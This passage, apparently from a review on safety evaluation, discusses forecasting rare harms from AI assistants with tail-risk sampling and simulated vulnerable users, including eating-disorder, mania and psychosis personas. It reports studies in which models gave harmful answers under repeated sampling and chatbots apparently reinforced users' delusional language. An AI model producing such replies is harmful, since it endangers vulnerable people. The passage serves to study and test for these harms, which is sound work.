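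Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate p with fewer samples. Rare outputs matter even for a single query. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once with its most likely reply, it gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of them. With 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. To avoid so many attempts, the researchers altered the model to make harmful replies more common, then reduced the weight of each reply according to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

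With an estimate of p for each query in a test set, they could predict the worst case among n new queries:

chance that at least one query is riskier than τ = 1 − (share of queries with risk τ or below)^n

If 1 query in 1,000 is riskier than the chosen limit τ, the chance of meeting at least one among 2,000 new queries is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. The researchers tested the formula on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests. They estimated the risks from 30% of the rewordings, and their predictions for the other 70% were close. This was a fairly easy test, because most of the new queries were rewordings of requests already included in the 30%.

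Like Angell and colleagues' sampling, a test built around vulnerable users includes rare cases more often than they occur, then gives them less weight to compensate. But the researchers could calculate the correct weights from the two models' probabilities, while the developer of the diet assistant can get them only by measuring how common each kind of user is.

The tail in both papers consists of queries or outputs, and it can differ greatly from a tail of people. A forecast about messages would be the same whether a thousand risky messages came from a thousand people or from one person over several months. A reply that harms someone may also look harmless. In Kempermann and colleagues' example, the calorie advice seems safe to a judge who sees only the query, so the query would get a low risk score even though the usual reply endangers someone recovering from anorexia.

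A developer could try to forecast rare, severe harms by estimating each simulated user's chance of harm and extrapolating from the ten highest estimates. If the simulated population is narrow, this would predict the worst cases in a larger but equally narrow population. Angell and colleagues' plan for longer conversations has the same weakness. They propose using a simulator to write the user's next messages, so the forecast would depend on how well the simulator represents the people at risk.

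### When vulnerable personas mislead

The simulated users in SIM-VAIL were trying to make the chatbots fail, which real patients rarely do. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the real risk because 30 profiles can't represent every patient, but users who push for failure could just as easily raise the scores above what real conversations would produce. A search can also find failures too rare to matter, which Jones and colleagues warn is a problem with methods that look for the worst possible prompt.

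The results for SIM-VAIL's healthy users weaken this objection, since the chatbots behaved better with them although they wanted the same things as the vulnerable users. Further evidence comes from simulated users with no instructions to provoke anything. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, had a model imitate Reddit users who often wrote about experiences such as paranoia or hallucinations, using five of each person's posts. Over 34 turns with a chatbot, the simulated users' language grew more like that of posts about delusions. For simulated users based on similar people without such posts, this resemblance stayed level or fell. The increase was much smaller when the chatbots took the user's current state into account, so their replies must have caused part of it. The simulator may have caused the rest, because a model that imitates frightened posts for 34 turns can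 gradually exaggerate them.

Exaggerating how often users come to harm distorts a comparison between two versions of an assistant less than it distorts an estimate of the harm rate. If simulated patients come to harm twice as often as real ones under both versions, the rates might be 40% and 10% instead of 20% and 5%, and the new version still looks four times as safe. But if the simulated patients are so fragile that nearly all of them come to harm under either version, the test will hide a real improvement.

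Variance collapse can also occur within the vulnerable group. Suppose 80% of people in a manic episode make it obvious in their messages, and the assistant harms 5% of them. The other 20% hide it, and the assistant harms 80% of them. The true conditional harm rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%. If every simulated patient makes the mania obvious, the measured rate is 5%, and the estimate for the whole population is 35 per million instead of 140.

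Some simulators seem to produce nearly the same person each time they are given the same profile. When Li and colleagues ran older patient simulators several times with the same short profile, the answers varied much less than those of SimAI's patients. SIM-VAIL's scores were also very consistent when the same profile was paired with the same chatbot again. The researchers present this consistency as evidence of reliable measurement, which it is, but we would also expect it if the simulated users barely varied between runs.

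A developer can respond by varying the users within the group, for example in how openly they describe their symptoms or how ill they are. The evidence that symptom networks help is modest. On Li and colleagues' main measure of variety, SimAI scored 0.39, compared with 0.33 for an ordinary model given the same profiles. Without the same measurement on real patients, we can't tell whether 0.39 is too little variety or too much. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees rated SimAI's patients the most authentic of four simulators, but less consistent in their roles than the best of the others. The developer also needs to estimate the prevalence of each new subgroup, and the share of manic users who hide their condition is even harder to measure than the share of users who are manic.

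The hardest harms to find are those nobody has thought of. Archiwaranguprok's scenarios come from harms that had already happened and reached the news. Suppose the developer builds personas around eating disorders, but the calorie target is also dangerous for people who inject insulin, because their blood sugar can fall too low if they suddenly eat much less. The search would miss these people. A population based on health records would include some of them even if nobody had foreseen the danger, although the model would still have to predict what happens when they cut their calories. This is a good reason to keep some typical users in the test and to add new personas when real users report a harm that the search missed.
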